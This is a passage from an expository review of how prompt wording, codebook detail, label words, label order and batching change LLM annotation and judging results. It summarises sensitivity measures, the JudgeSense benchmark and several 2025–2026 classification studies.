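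Gains and losses can cancel out almost exactly in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an example with two models rather than two prompts. On a test of common-sense reasoning, 241 items were answered correctly by only one of the models, 121 by one and 120 by the other.

Another version of the test, used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it, which would lower 13.3 to 12.0. An exact version calculates the probability of the split directly, as if each text were a coin toss, and is safer when there are few such texts. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives the example of an 8 to 1 split, for which the probability is 0.039. The choice of version rarely matters for a lopsided split, but it can decide whether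 a borderline result counts as significant. In one comparison in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, the ordinary version gave 0.049 and the exact version 0.054, on either side of the customary 0.05 threshold.

A change in wording can alter many individual labels without producing a significant difference in accuracy. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared prompts that asked GPT-5-mini to check generated answers for hallucinations. Between two of the prompts, kappa with the human labels changed by no more than 0.02, and McNemar's test found no significant difference in accuracy. Many labels could still have changed, with changes toward and away from the human labels roughly cancelling out.

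### Measures for many rewordings

With dozens of prompts, a table of every pair becomes unwieldy. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two summary measures. Both start from the share of prompts under which a text *x* receives each label *y*. With *Q* prompts that each return one label, this is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q}\mathbf{1}[y_j(x)=y]$$

Sensitivity is the entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its maximum for *C* categories:

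$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\ln p(y\mid x)$$

Sensitivity is 0 if every prompt gives the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly divided. Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive or negative under 30 different prompts. A split of 24 to 6 gives a sensitivity of 0.72, and a split of 29 to 1 already gives 0.21. Because sensitivity rises steeply with the first few changed labels, an average of 0.2 does not mean that a fifth of the labels changed.

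Consistency compares two texts, *x* and *x′*, that belong to the same category:

$$C(x,x')=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')\right|$$

If a model labels one positive review "positive" under 27 of 30 prompts and another under 15, their consistency is 0.6. Errica and colleagues average this over all pairs in a category. When sensitivity is above zero, they take high consistency as a sign that rewordings cause similar mistakes throughout the category, which a better prompt might fix. Low consistency suggests that the problem is in the model.

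One study tested four models on five datasets with 30 rewordings of the task description. With a short prompt, Llama 3 70B's labels changed less across rewordings when it sorted scientific papers into seven fields than when it sorted questions into six types, but they were wrong more often. Average sensitivity was 0.043 on the papers and 0.127 on the questions, while F1 was 0.63 on the papers and 0.85 on the questions. Consistency on the papers was 0.48.

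Errica and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed, but neither of their formulas corrects for chance differences between runs of the same prompt. Any label that changes by chance adds to the measured sensitivity. Computing the same entropy for 30 reruns of one prompt would give a baseline for comparison.

### JudgeSense

JudgeSense, a benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, builds repeat noise into its measure. Its 880 items cover four judging tasks. The model decides whether a statement is factually correct (250 items), rates the coherence of a text from 1 to 5 (250), picks the more relevant of two passages (250), or picks the better of two responses (130). Each task has five prompt wordings, and each item uses two of them. One pair is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Fact-check the statement below. Reply YES (correct) or NO (incorrect)".

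The study ran 25 models from eight developers, none of them OpenAI, and all but one at temperature 0. It ran each prompt twice and subtracted the average repeat agreement from the agreement between wordings. To see what this difference measures, let *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ be the probabilities that a model gives label *k* to an item under the two wordings. The expected difference is

$$\sum_k p_kq_k-\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\right)=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2$$

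The loss is zero only if the two wordings produce exactly the same probabilities, which almost never happens. Showing that the loss is greater than zero therefore proves little, so the study also tested whether it exceeded 2 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this threshold after seeing the first model's results.

The formula also shows that noise can hide a wording effect. If a rewording changes a certain "yes" into a certain "no", the loss is 100 points. If it changes the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.3, the more likely answer also reverses, but the loss is only 16 points. Noise also reduced the measured loss when Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence through agent software that did not expose the temperature setting. Its repeat agreement fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured loss from rewording fell from 20.6 points to 12.4. The study therefore set aside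 11 of its 98 combinations of model and task, in which repeat agreement was below 90%.

The remaining results, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Models | Average loss from rewording | 95% interval from resampling texts | 95% interval allowing for shared developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rated 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 | 16.7 to 19.1 | 11.4 to 24.8 |
| Factual correctness, yes or no | 24 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 | 2.9 to 8.5 |
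| Better response, A or B | 20 | 4.5 | 4.0 to 6.6 | 1.6 to 7.4 |
| More relevant passage, A or B | 24 | 3.4 | 3.0 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 5.8 |

The first set of intervals reflects only the choice of texts and comes from slightly different averages (17.9, 5.8, 5.2 and 3.8). The second set is based on the study's standard errors, which account for models from one developer tending to behave alike, so it is a better guide to what another developer's model might do. In the second set, only coherence and factual correctness clearly exceeded the 2-point threshold.

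The rating task was the least stable largely because it offers five answers. A small change in the model's assessment can turn a 4 into a 3, while a less confident "yes" is still a "yes". When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4, or from about three times the loss for factual correctness to about 1.3 times. Most disagreements on the full scale were by a single point. A different dividing line would have given a different reduction, so the exact share of the loss due to the scale is uncertain.

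The models were also poor at this task. The best matched the human rating on 45.2% of texts, compared with 34.8% for always answering "4". A model's answers are presumably easier to change when it has little basis for choosing between neighboring ratings. But the effect ranged from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Among three sizes of Qwen3, the effect was not reliably smaller for the larger models.

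Rewording a prompt can also change how often the model gives a readable verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of requests to compare passages from a medical collection. Of its other replies, 32.7% were unreadable under one group of wordings and 12.2% under the other. The study counted unreadable replies as disagreements and left out refusals. It excluded this combination of model and collection from its main results because repeat agreement was only 78.9%.

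### Checking that two prompts ask the same thing

All these measures assume that the same label is correct under both wordings. The first version of JudgeSense, from April 2026, broke that assumption. Four of its five prompts for factual correctness used "yes" for an accurate response, but the fifth asked whether the response contained errors, so "yes" meant it was inaccurate. A model that judged a response correctly under both kinds of prompt had to give opposite answers, which the program counted as a disagreement.

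In that version, eight of the nine models gave consistent answers on only about 63% of the factual pairs. Correcting for the reversed answers raised the figure to 100% for all eight. Bellibatlu and colleagues have since withdrawn the data and removed the reversed prompt, so the numbers are useful only for illustrating the error.

The first version included an equivalence check. GPT-4o-mini read 500 pairs of prompts to check whether both prompts in each pair asked a judge to do the same thing in different words, and it approved 494. It was partly right, since both prompts asked for a judgment of factual accuracy, but the check did not cover what the labels meant. A simple alternative is to write down the correct answer to one plainly true statement and one plainly false one under every prompt, which would have exposed the reversed prompt immediately.

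Models of different sizes from different developers had almost the same agreement rate, which suggests a fault in the prompts rather than a weakness that all the models happened to share. When an ordinary prompt was paired with the reversed one, the answers differed about 97% of the time. Random yes-or-no answers would agree on about half the items, so agreement near zero usually means the labels have swapped meanings.

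Perfect agreement can be just as suspect. Eight of the nine models answered "A" in every comparison of two responses, and all nine did so in every comparison of two passages. These answers were perfectly consistent, but they gave no evidence about the effect of wording. The current version of the test presents each pair in both orders, and the models no longer answer "A" every time. Counting how often each label occurs would reveal this problem in any study.

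In the current version, a program checks that paired prompts permit the same answers, use them in the same direction, name the right quality to judge and are not near-duplicates. No person or model rated whether the new pairs are equivalent, so equivalence is a stated assumption of the study. Errica and colleagues also assume equivalence, because they instructed language models to write rewordings that preserve the meaning.

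Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, avoid much of the difficulty by testing only typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They argue that rewriting whole sentences in effect creates a new measuring instrument, which needs its own reliability test. That is reasonable for a researcher who will keep to one prompt, but less helpful for comparing studies whose prompts differ, because such a comparison has to account for the differences between the instruments.

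Small edits to the prompt can still provide a second baseline, in addition to repeated runs of the same prompt. On a server without run-to-run noise, repeated runs always agree, so every label that changes with the prompt counts as an effect of wording. But suppose an extra line break changes 8 labels in 100 and a full rewording changes 10. Most of the changes from the rewording may be in borderline texts, whose labels almost any edit could change.

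## How much the prompt says about the task

If a prompt leaves part of the task unstated, the model has to fill in the missing part, and rewording the prompt can change how it does so. A page of rules would leave less to fill in, so rewording it would change less. Some researchers now argue that unstated requirements account for much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies.

### From a bare cue to a codebook

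A prompt can describe the film-review task at several levels of detail:

| Level | What the model receives with the review | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Bare cue | "Sentiment:" | The task, the labels and their meaning |
| Instruction with a label list | "Decide whether the review is positive or negative" | What counts as positive |
| One-line definitions | The same, plus "positive means the writer would see the film again" | How to treat unclear cases |
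| Codebook | Definitions, rules for unclear cases, background and often examples | Cases that no rule covers |

A codebook is the set of written rules that researchers give to human annotators. Part of one for film reviews might look like this:

```
Positive: the writer would recommend the film or see it again.
- A recommendation with reservations still counts as positive.
- Praise for the actors alone does not count.
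- If the writer recommends the film only to children, choose
  negative.
```

Researchers call a prompt underspecified if it leaves out the instruction, the label set or the meaning of the categories, but they differ on how much detail is enough. Pecher and colleagues treat a prompt of about 25 words as well specified if it states the task and lists the labels. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) uses a similar prompt as its minimal condition and compares it with codebooks of 1,000 to 1,500 words.

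### Why gaps could make wording matter

The argument is easier to follow with a simplified formula. Suppose a prompt allows several readings *t* of the task. The probability of label *y* for text *x* is then an average over the readings, weighted by how strongly the prompt suggests each one:

$$P(y\mid x,\text{prompt})=\sum_t P(t\mid\text{prompt})\,P(y\mid x,t)$$

For the thin-plot review, the probability of "positive" might be 0.95 if the label means that the writer would see the film again, and 0.20 if it means that the film is well made. If a vague prompt gives the two readings equal weight, the overall probability of "positive" is 0.58. A rewording that lowers the first reading's weight to 0.35 reduces that probability to 0.46, which changes the label. With a definition in the prompt, the first reading might have a weight of 0.97 under one wording and 0.93 under another. The probability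 of "positive" is then 0.93 or 0.90, so the label stays the same.

Nobody has shown that a chat model keeps a list of readings like this, and the numbers are invented. But the formula indicates that a definition would not help if the text is borderline even under the right reading, or if the model keeps using its own reading despite the definition.

People also disagree when the rules are vague. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three human coders apply the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. When they clarified a vague codebook, agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement also rose for most of the recent models, but it fell for two small older ones, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The coders were the study's three authors, so outsiders might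 have gained less from the clearer rules. If trained readers agree so poorly on what a rule means, a model that changes its label when the rule is reworded may not be making a mistake.

A model may guess an unstated requirement correctly but not do so reliably. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements on three tasks by leaving some of them out of the prompt. Models often met the missing requirements anyway, but inconsistently, and they were more likely to stop meeting them after a model update. Putting every requirement into one prompt also hurt performance, because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions.

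### Bare cues against short instructions

Pecher and colleagues tested the argument on prompts that give little information about the task. For each dataset, they used ten of these minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts. A typical minimal prompt gave the review followed by "All in all, the film was". The instruction prompts stated the task and listed the permitted labels.

The difference was largest on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy varied by about 20–30% across the minimal prompts but only about 2–3% across the instructions. Results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B show how such a gap can arise. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options, seven of the minimal prompts averaged 52.7% accuracy and the other three averaged 22.4%, slightly worse than guessing. Each option letter had an average probability of 3% under the seven prompts but only about 0.02% under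 the other three, which is so low that the choice of letter is close to arbitrary.

However, the ten instructions were more alike than the ten minimal prompts. Every instruction for MMLU ended with "Answer:", which encourages the model to respond with a letter. Only two of the minimal prompts did, and others ended with "Everything points to" or with the question. The shared ending, rather than the instruction itself, may explain part of the smaller variation. Giving both sets the same mix of endings would separate the two effects.

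Instructions helped less consistently on ordinary text classification. Some small or old base models did worse with them, perhaps because they could not handle the extra text. The chat versions almost always did better with instructions.

The clearest exception was AG News, a dataset of news items in four topics. With label-token scoring, minimal prompts were often more accurate than instructions on this dataset. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, even the minimal prompts that gave the labels the least probability averaged about 66% accuracy, against about 63% for the instructions. A model can therefore rank the labels usefully even when it gives them all very little probability. Pecher and colleagues suspect that something about the dataset is responsible for the exception.

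The instructions looked unhelpful when judged by label probabilities alone, but this exception disappeared when the models had to write an answer. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B labeled 8.6% of the news items correctly with minimal prompts and 68.0% with instructions. A reply that contained no label, or more than one, counted as wrong, and a minimal prompt does little to make the model write exactly one.

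Pecher and colleagues also tested whether a minimal prompt affects only the model's final choice of words or its earlier processing as well. A language model computes its output in successive stages called layers. The researchers trained a separate classifier on the output of each layer to recover the correct label. Minimal prompts made the labels harder to recover, especially for multiple-choice questions, so omitting the instruction affects more than the format of the reply.

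The first version of the paper described this internal effect as marginal. It relied on linear classifiers, which did worse than random guessing on the later layers. The latest version uses classifiers that can detect more complicated patterns, and these did not fail in the same way. However, a classifier trained on many labelled texts may find information that the model never uses, so the test shows what information a layer contains but not whether that information determines the answer.

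### Codebooks written for people

Çelebi and Penczynski studied prompts that go well beyond a short instruction. They took three codebooks from experimental economics that human annotators had already used. One separates promises from empty talk in messages from a game about contributing to a shared fund. The other two sort messages by level of strategic thinking, with four levels for a voting game and six for a set of coordination games. A level-0 player ignores what others will do, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

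The full prompts reproduced the codebooks almost word for word, leaving out material such as payment details and software instructions. The minimal prompts cut the category definitions to one sentence and dropped the background. For the voting game, that sentence was a request for a level of 0, 1, 2 or 3, with no explanation of what the numbers meant.

Çelebi and Penczynski ran GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two open Qwen 3.5 models with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters. In March and April 2026 they made about 703,000 requests, covering 1,182 combinations of model, task and prompt. These are GPT 5.4's results, as percentages of labels that matched the human ones (some of them calculated from the reported gains):

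| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Minimal, with reasoning | 82.7 | 35.9 | 69.3 |
| Minimal, with examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full codebook | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full codebook, with reasoning | 73.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Full codebook, with examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

The codebook raised accuracy by more than 30 points on both strategic-thinking tasks but had no significant effect on promises. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that a model can recognize a promise without being given a definition, whereas "level 2" is a technical term that the prompt has to explain. The other models fit this pattern. On the voting game, the codebook raised the large Qwen model's accuracy from 50.1% to 83.0% and the small one's from 53.1% to 70.8%. On promises, it lowered the large model's accuracy from 70.5% to 66.2%.

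With the minimal prompt, the two larger models did no better on the voting game than the two smaller ones. A more capable model can't work out an arbitrary numbering that nobody has explained. The result also shows that a task instruction and a label list are not enough for an unfamiliar category, though they were enough to steady the answers in many of Pecher and colleagues' tests.

The experiment also varied the parts of the codebook separately. When the voting-game prompt lacked full definitions, explaining the theory helped considerably, but describing only the game helped little or even hurt. Including both partly made up for the missing definitions. With full definitions, the background made little difference to the larger models. The smaller models did best with full definitions and little or no background, so a long codebook can contain more than a small model can use.

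#### Reasoning without definitions

The table gives little evidence that a chat model can make up for missing category definitions on the strategic-thinking tasks by writing out its reasoning before it answers. When the prompt did not define the levels, reasoning lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy on the voting game by 11.5 points and raised it on the coordination games by 19.7 points. Even on the coordination games, accuracy was 11.6 points higher with the codebook alone than with reasoning alone. When the prompt included the codebook, reasoning added almost nothing to accuracy on either task.

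The loss on the voting game may have occurred because the model settled on its own meaning for the four numbers and then applied it consistently. More careful reasoning about the wrong categories would produce more errors. The study does not test this explanation.

For promises, however, reasoning with the minimal prompt gave 82.7%, 8.5 points better than the codebook alone, and adding the codebook removed this gain. Smaller models also gained between 6.5 and 9.4 points on promises from reasoning with the codebook. So reasoning can help with a familiar category, and Çelebi and Penczynski's general conclusion that it cannot replace a codebook holds mainly for technical categories.

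#### Examples as a source of definitions

Examples can convey what a category means even if the prompt never defines it. Adding the codebook's examples to the minimal prompt raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 16.6 points on promises and 37.4 on the voting game. On both tasks, the minimal prompt with examples did about as well as the complete codebook. On the coordination games, where the codebook had only five examples for six levels, adding the written rules raised accuracy by another 11.6 points.

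The result for promises is some evidence against the idea that the model had already learned the category. If it had learned what the annotators meant by a promise, it should have scored above 73%, and examples should have helped less. Perhaps it applied a reasonable definition that differed from theirs, and 21 examples conveyed the difference better than the written rules did. The annotators also had trouble with the category. Before they resolved their disagreements, their agreement was only 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

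#### Less to gain from layout and framing

If the argument about underspecification is right, changes in presentation should matter less once a codebook is in the prompt. Çelebi and Penczynski compared four other layouts with their usual headings and bullet points, which gave 48 comparisons across the models and tasks. With minimal prompts, accuracy changed significantly in 12 of the 48 comparisons, but with full codebooks it changed significantly in only two.

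Adding a sentence that named the kind of experiment, or assigning the model a role such as behavioral economist, had significant effects in 18 of 36 comparisons with minimal prompts and four of 36 with codebooks. Three of those four were gains of about 3 to 4 points for GPT 5.4, all due to the added sentence, which named the game used in the experiment. Naming the game gives the model information about the task, so it changes more than the presentation. With minimal prompts, the same change could help one model and hurt another.

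Once the codebook was complete, expanding it by 50–275% made no significant difference for GPT 5.4, and neither did adding the same amount of irrelevant material. Translating the prompt into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one point for all four models when the prompt contained no examples.

These tests measured changes in accuracy, though, and many labels can change without affecting it. The threshold for significance was also strict, at 0.1%. If a new layout changed whether the label was right for 50 of the 493 voting-game messages, at least 37 of those changes would have to go in the same direction to count as significant, a difference of 4.9 points in accuracy. The results therefore rule out large and consistent effects of layout, but not moderate ones.

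The choice of texts probably also made the labels look steadier. Çelebi and Penczynski kept only the messages on which both annotators agreed, which removed many of the borderline cases that rewording is most likely to affect. Their codebooks were unusually detailed, with definitions based on formal theory, and the messages came from games with known rules and a narrow vocabulary. They acknowledge that layout and framing may matter more for tweets or parliamentary speeches, and with the sparser codebooks common in other fields.

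### When a definition conflicts with the model's own idea

Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that researchers can tell a prompt is well specified if the labels stay stable when it is reworded. But the labels would also stay stable if the model ignored the definitions and relied on its own idea of each category. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes the codebook as the main way to control the quality of a model's annotations, but this works only if the model follows the codebook over its own idea of a category when the two conflict.

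Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the titles of US congressional bills into 21 policy topics. The codebook files abortion under civil rights, but in early trials the models often labeled abortion bills "health", a sensible choice for anyone who hasn't read the codebook. The researchers therefore wrote a note stating that abortion belongs under civil rights.

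They then tested every combination of three additions to the prompt, namely descriptions of the topics, a set of clarifying notes and a few examples for each topic. The descriptions also listed abortion rights under civil rights. GPT-4o, classifying one title at a time, gave these results:

| Prompt | Accuracy on all topics | Civil rights bills found | "Health" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
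| Topic names only | 68.9% | 47.9% | 71.6% |
| Names and notes | 72.4% | 55.3% | 78.5% |
| Names and descriptions | 75.4% | 63.8% | 78.9% |

One would expect this if abortion bills moved from "health" to "civil rights". The evidence is indirect, because Gunes and colleagues added nine notes at once and did not report abortion bills separately. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4o missed more than a third of the bills coded as civil rights.

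Notes can also do harm. One of the nine placed interstate highways under public lands, although the codebook's description lists highway construction under transportation. With the notes and no descriptions, the share of transportation bills that GPT-4o found fell from 71.9% to 54.9%. It found more of the public lands bills, but a smaller share of its "public lands" labels were correct. The highway note probably explains much of this. Overall accuracy still rose by 3.5 points, so a researcher who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

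Adding descriptions produced most of the benefit. Descriptions alone brought GPT-4o to 75.4%, and all three additions together brought it to 76.2%. Gemini rose from 71.1% with topic names only to 75.2% with descriptions and 77.1% with all three additions. Examples alone helped less, adding 0.8 points for GPT-4o and 1.5 for Gemini.

Other evidence suggests that small models follow definitions less readily. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave each category the definition of a different one. A prompt might define "rally" with the codebook's entry for a march. A model that follows the definitions should then call a march a "rally", while one that relies on the usual meanings should still call it a "march".

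On news reports of US protests, Mistral 7B's answers matched the new definitions for 10.8% of texts, about as often as random guessing among eight categories would, and matched the original labels for 55.8%. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, 12.9% of answers matched the new definitions, 20.9% matched the original labels, and most matched neither. Further training on human-labelled texts made the models' answers match the original labels more often in every case, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points, but rarely made them match the new definitions more often.

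This is a harder test than the abortion case. A model that puts abortion under civil rights only has to move the boundary between two familiar categories, whereas calling a march a "rally" goes against the ordinary meaning of the words. Mistral 7B is also small and old. GPT-5.4 followed definitions much more readily when the label names were made up, as in Lin's experiment with workplace messages, because the names had no ordinary meaning to compete with the definitions.

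The benefit of correct definitions depended on how much the category names already conveyed. Mishra and colleagues report weighted F1, the average of the categories' F1 scores, weighted by category size. For the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, adding the codebook raised weighted F1 from 0.591 to 0.704 on the violence reports, whose categories depend partly on who attacked whom. On the protest reports, the score fell slightly, from 0.664 to 0.652. The model may have learned nearly as much from words like "rally" and "march" as from the codebook.

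### Many texts in one prompt

A long codebook is expensive to send with every text, so researchers sometimes send it once with a batch of texts and ask for a list of labels. Each text's label can then be influenced by the other texts in the prompt, even though they are unlabeled.

Gunes and colleagues measured this on a second task, in which the models labeled Americans' answers to a survey question about the country's most important problem as emotional or neutral. They again tested three additions, but here the note was not a definition. It gave the expected share of neutral answers, about 75%, and asked the model to aim for a similar mix. Accuracy changed as follows with the number of answers in each prompt:

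| Model and prompt | 1 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, label names only | 48.6% | 74.9% | 87.0% | 87.7% |
| Gemini, all three additions | 88.8% | 90.8% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o, label names only | 72.4% | 76.8% | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o, label descriptions | 88.1% | 83.1% | 78.4% | 78.0% |

When given one answer at a time and no definitions, Gemini did much worse than if it had labelled every answer neutral. Putting 100 answers in the prompt helped almost as much as adding a description, a note and examples. A plausible reason is that most complaints about the country sound emotional in isolation, and a batch provides some of the missing information by showing the model how strongly worded other answers are.

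This influence can also be too strong. When Gemini had both the description and the note, it found 90% of the emotional answers when labeling them one at a time but only 43% in batches of 300. With the description alone, GPT-4o made the opposite mistake and labeled too many answers "emotional". In batches of 100, only 52% of its "emotional" labels were correct, compared with nearly all of its "neutral" ones. Neither model had a batch size that worked well with every prompt.

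Batching affected accuracy less for the congressional bills, with one large exception. When Gemini had descriptions but no notes or examples, its accuracy fell from 75.2% with single titles to 63.6% with 1,000 titles in a prompt. When it also had the notes, its accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 76.5%. GPT-4o lost at most a few points with 1,000 titles, whichever prompt it was given.

Batching several texts into one prompt saves money and can improve accuracy, but each label then depends partly on the other texts in the prompt. A researcher comparing two wordings should therefore use the same batches, with the texts in the same order, for both. Otherwise, some labels may change because of differences in the batches rather than the wording.

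## The choice and order of label words

A researcher who sorts comments by their stance on a claim might label the favorable ones "agree", "support", "pro" or "A". Even if the codebook gives the category the same precise definition each time, a chat model may sort some comments differently depending on the label.

A label word affects the model's answer in two ways. It is part of the prompt, so it changes **h**, the numbers from which the model computes its reply. It is also a possible reply with its own learned weights **w**ᵢ, so two words for the same category can get different probabilities even from the same **h**. Both effects depend on how people used the word in the training text. For example, "support" also appears in sentences about money and customer service, "pro" is also short for "professional", and "A" is also the English article, which can begin a reply that contains no label.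 Common words also tend to start with a higher probability than rare ones, whatever the text to be classified contains.

### When a synonym changes the category

Replacing a label word with an apparent synonym can change the task. Refuting a claim means showing that it is false, but disagreeing with it takes only an opinion. Someone who comments "I don't buy it, though I can't say why" disagrees with the claim but doesn't refute it. If a researcher changes the label "disagree" to "refute" and the model stops applying it to that comment, the model has interpreted the new word correctly. "Neutral" and "neither" also differ. A comment on another subject is neither for nor against the claim, but it isn't obviously neutral about it.

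Defining a label in the prompt helps separate the effect of the word itself from the effect of a change in the category's meaning. If the prompts define both "refute" and its alternative as covering any comment that rejects the claim, the category is the same under both names, and any remaining difference beyond chance comes from the word itself. Without a definition, the researcher can read the texts whose labels changed and check whether each new label fits the ordinary meaning of the new word.

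### Synonyms on nine stance datasets

Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, tested synonyms for label words on nine English datasets of debates, news and social media posts. The datasets already used different names for similar categories. The researchers pooled these names, added synonyms and antonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and from Claude, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. This gave 31 label sets for each dataset with two categories and between 62 and 248 for the others. The prompt asked for the stance of one text toward another and listed the single-word options without defining them.

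These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | Original label words | Worst set | Original set | Average | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| perspectrum | support, undermine | 0.376 | 0.809 | 0.832 | 0.909 |
| ibmcs | pro, con | 0.300 | 0.759 | 0.805 | 0.898 |
| snopes | agree, refute | 0.435 | 0.660 | 0.668 | 0.748 |
| scd | for, against | 0.629 | 0.749 | 0.737 | 0.769 |
| emergent | for, against, observing | 0.166 | 0.494 | 0.496 | 0.660 |
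| semeval | favour, against, neither | 0.456 | 0.676 | 0.652 | 0.735 |
| vast | pro, con, neutral | 0.175 | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.409 |
| rumoureval | support, deny, query, comment | 0.320 | 0.480 | 0.488 | 0.584 |
| arc | agree, disagree, discuss, unrelated | 0.252 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.466 |

The scores are macro-F1, except on rumoureval, where the study used a score that gives "support" and "deny" the most weight. The other two models in this part of the study were Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5-xl (3 billion parameters). The gap between the best and worst label sets exceeded 0.1 in all 27 combinations of model and dataset, and 0.2 in 21 of them.

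The usual risk is smaller than the widest gap, from 0.300 to 0.898 on ibmcs, suggests. The average there was 0.805, so most sets worked well and a few failed badly. A model that gave every text in an evenly split two-way dataset the same label would have a macro-F1 of 0.33, so the worst set may have led Llama 3.1 to give nearly every text the same label.

Li, Zhao and Scarton describe two failures of this kind. When the options for the semeval tweets were "support", "deny" and "neither", Flan-T5 tended to answer "support" every time. "Deny" may have been a poor fit because these tweets are about people and topics as well as claims, and people don't use "deny" to mean opposing a politician. On the emergent dataset, Llama 3 overused "con" when the options were "pro", "con" and "neutral", and scored only 0.387.

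Scoring errors probably explain little of the variation, since more than 95% of the replies were exactly one of the permitted words. Missing definitions explain some of it. When the researchers added a sentence on what each label meant, Llama 3's score with "pro", "con" and "neutral" rose to 0.560, well below the 0.740 that its best label set reached without definitions. The same addition lowered Flan-T5's worst score on emergent from 0.487 to 0.378.

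All three models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the prompts were short. The results show that an ordinary label word can ruin a small model's answers, but they are weak evidence about a frontier model given a full codebook.

### The order of the list and longer labels

A model's input encodes the position of every token, so the same labels in another order produce a different **h**. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) uses this to explain why prompted classification can depend on the order of the label list.

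Li, Zhao and Scarton found that reordering the list of labels changed Flan-T5's score by an average of 0.015 to 0.036, depending on the dataset. The averages were 0.029 to 0.077 for Llama 3 and 0.044 to 0.158 for Llama 3.1, with the largest on the emergent dataset. The researchers call the influence limited, which is fair for Flan-T5 but not for Llama 3.1.

They also reordered the words in the label sets that had done best and worst in the original order. The best sets never gained as much as 0.1 and sometimes lost more than 0.2, while some of the worst improved substantially. The researchers conclude that someone who has already found a good set gains little by trying other orders. However, the pattern is probably due in part to selection. A set that ranked first in one order probably owed some of its success to that order, so its score will tend to fall in any other. Similarly, the score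 of a set that ranked last will tend to rise.

Longer labels made little difference on average. On six of the datasets, the researchers expanded words such as "agree" into phrases such as "agree with the claim", at three levels of detail. The average change was below 0.06 in most cases. But one good label set lost more than 0.2 on rumoureval, and one poor label set gained about 0.2 on ibmcs.

A phrase like "agree with the claim" adds almost nothing to a prompt that already asks for the stance toward the claim. Extra words may help more if they describe the texts. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) classified Reddit responses to misinformation with generic labels and then with labels written for each topic. The topic-specific labels helped most with environmental misinformation, where the comments used terms that matched the labels. For health and immigration, the generic labels worked about as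 well as the specific ones.

### Choosing label words without labelled texts

Li, Zhao and Scarton also propose a way to choose a label set when no correct labels are available. It uses the model's neurons, the units inside each layer that each output a number. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the candidate label sets, with the categories always in the same order.
2. Run the prompt with each set on 100 unlabelled texts.
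3. For each text, record the outputs of the last layer's neurons at the first token of the predicted label, and compute their kurtosis.
4. Average the kurtosis over the texts and choose the set with the lowest average.

Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values dominate. If *a* is a neuron's output and *μ* is the mean output of all the neurons, then

$$K=\frac{E[(a-\mu)^4]}{\left(E[(a-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

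Kurtosis is high when a few neurons' outputs are far from the rest. If half the neurons output 1 and the other half −1, the kurtosis is 1. If 99 in 100 output 0 and the last outputs 10, it is about 98. In research on compressing models, extreme values predict how much performance a model will lose. This led the researchers to guess that extreme values might also predict poor label words, and they tested this.

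Kurtosis is only weakly related to performance. Across three models and 11 datasets (the nine on stance and two on news and tweet topics), the rank correlation between them ranged from −0.60 to 0.24. The study reports 21 of the 33 correlations as statistically significant, and five have the wrong sign. Even a correlation of −0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in rank.

On separate test texts, the chosen labels beat the datasets' original ones in 21 of 22 comparisons for the two Llama models. One of the largest gains was Llama 3's rise from 0.549 to 0.768 on ibmcs. For Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Flan-T5, the chosen labels won only 20 of 33 comparisons, and some of the losses were large. The bigger Flan-T5 model's score fell from 0.760 to 0.616 on scd and from 0.918 to 0.774 on AG News. That model's training data included AG News, which probably favored the original labels there.

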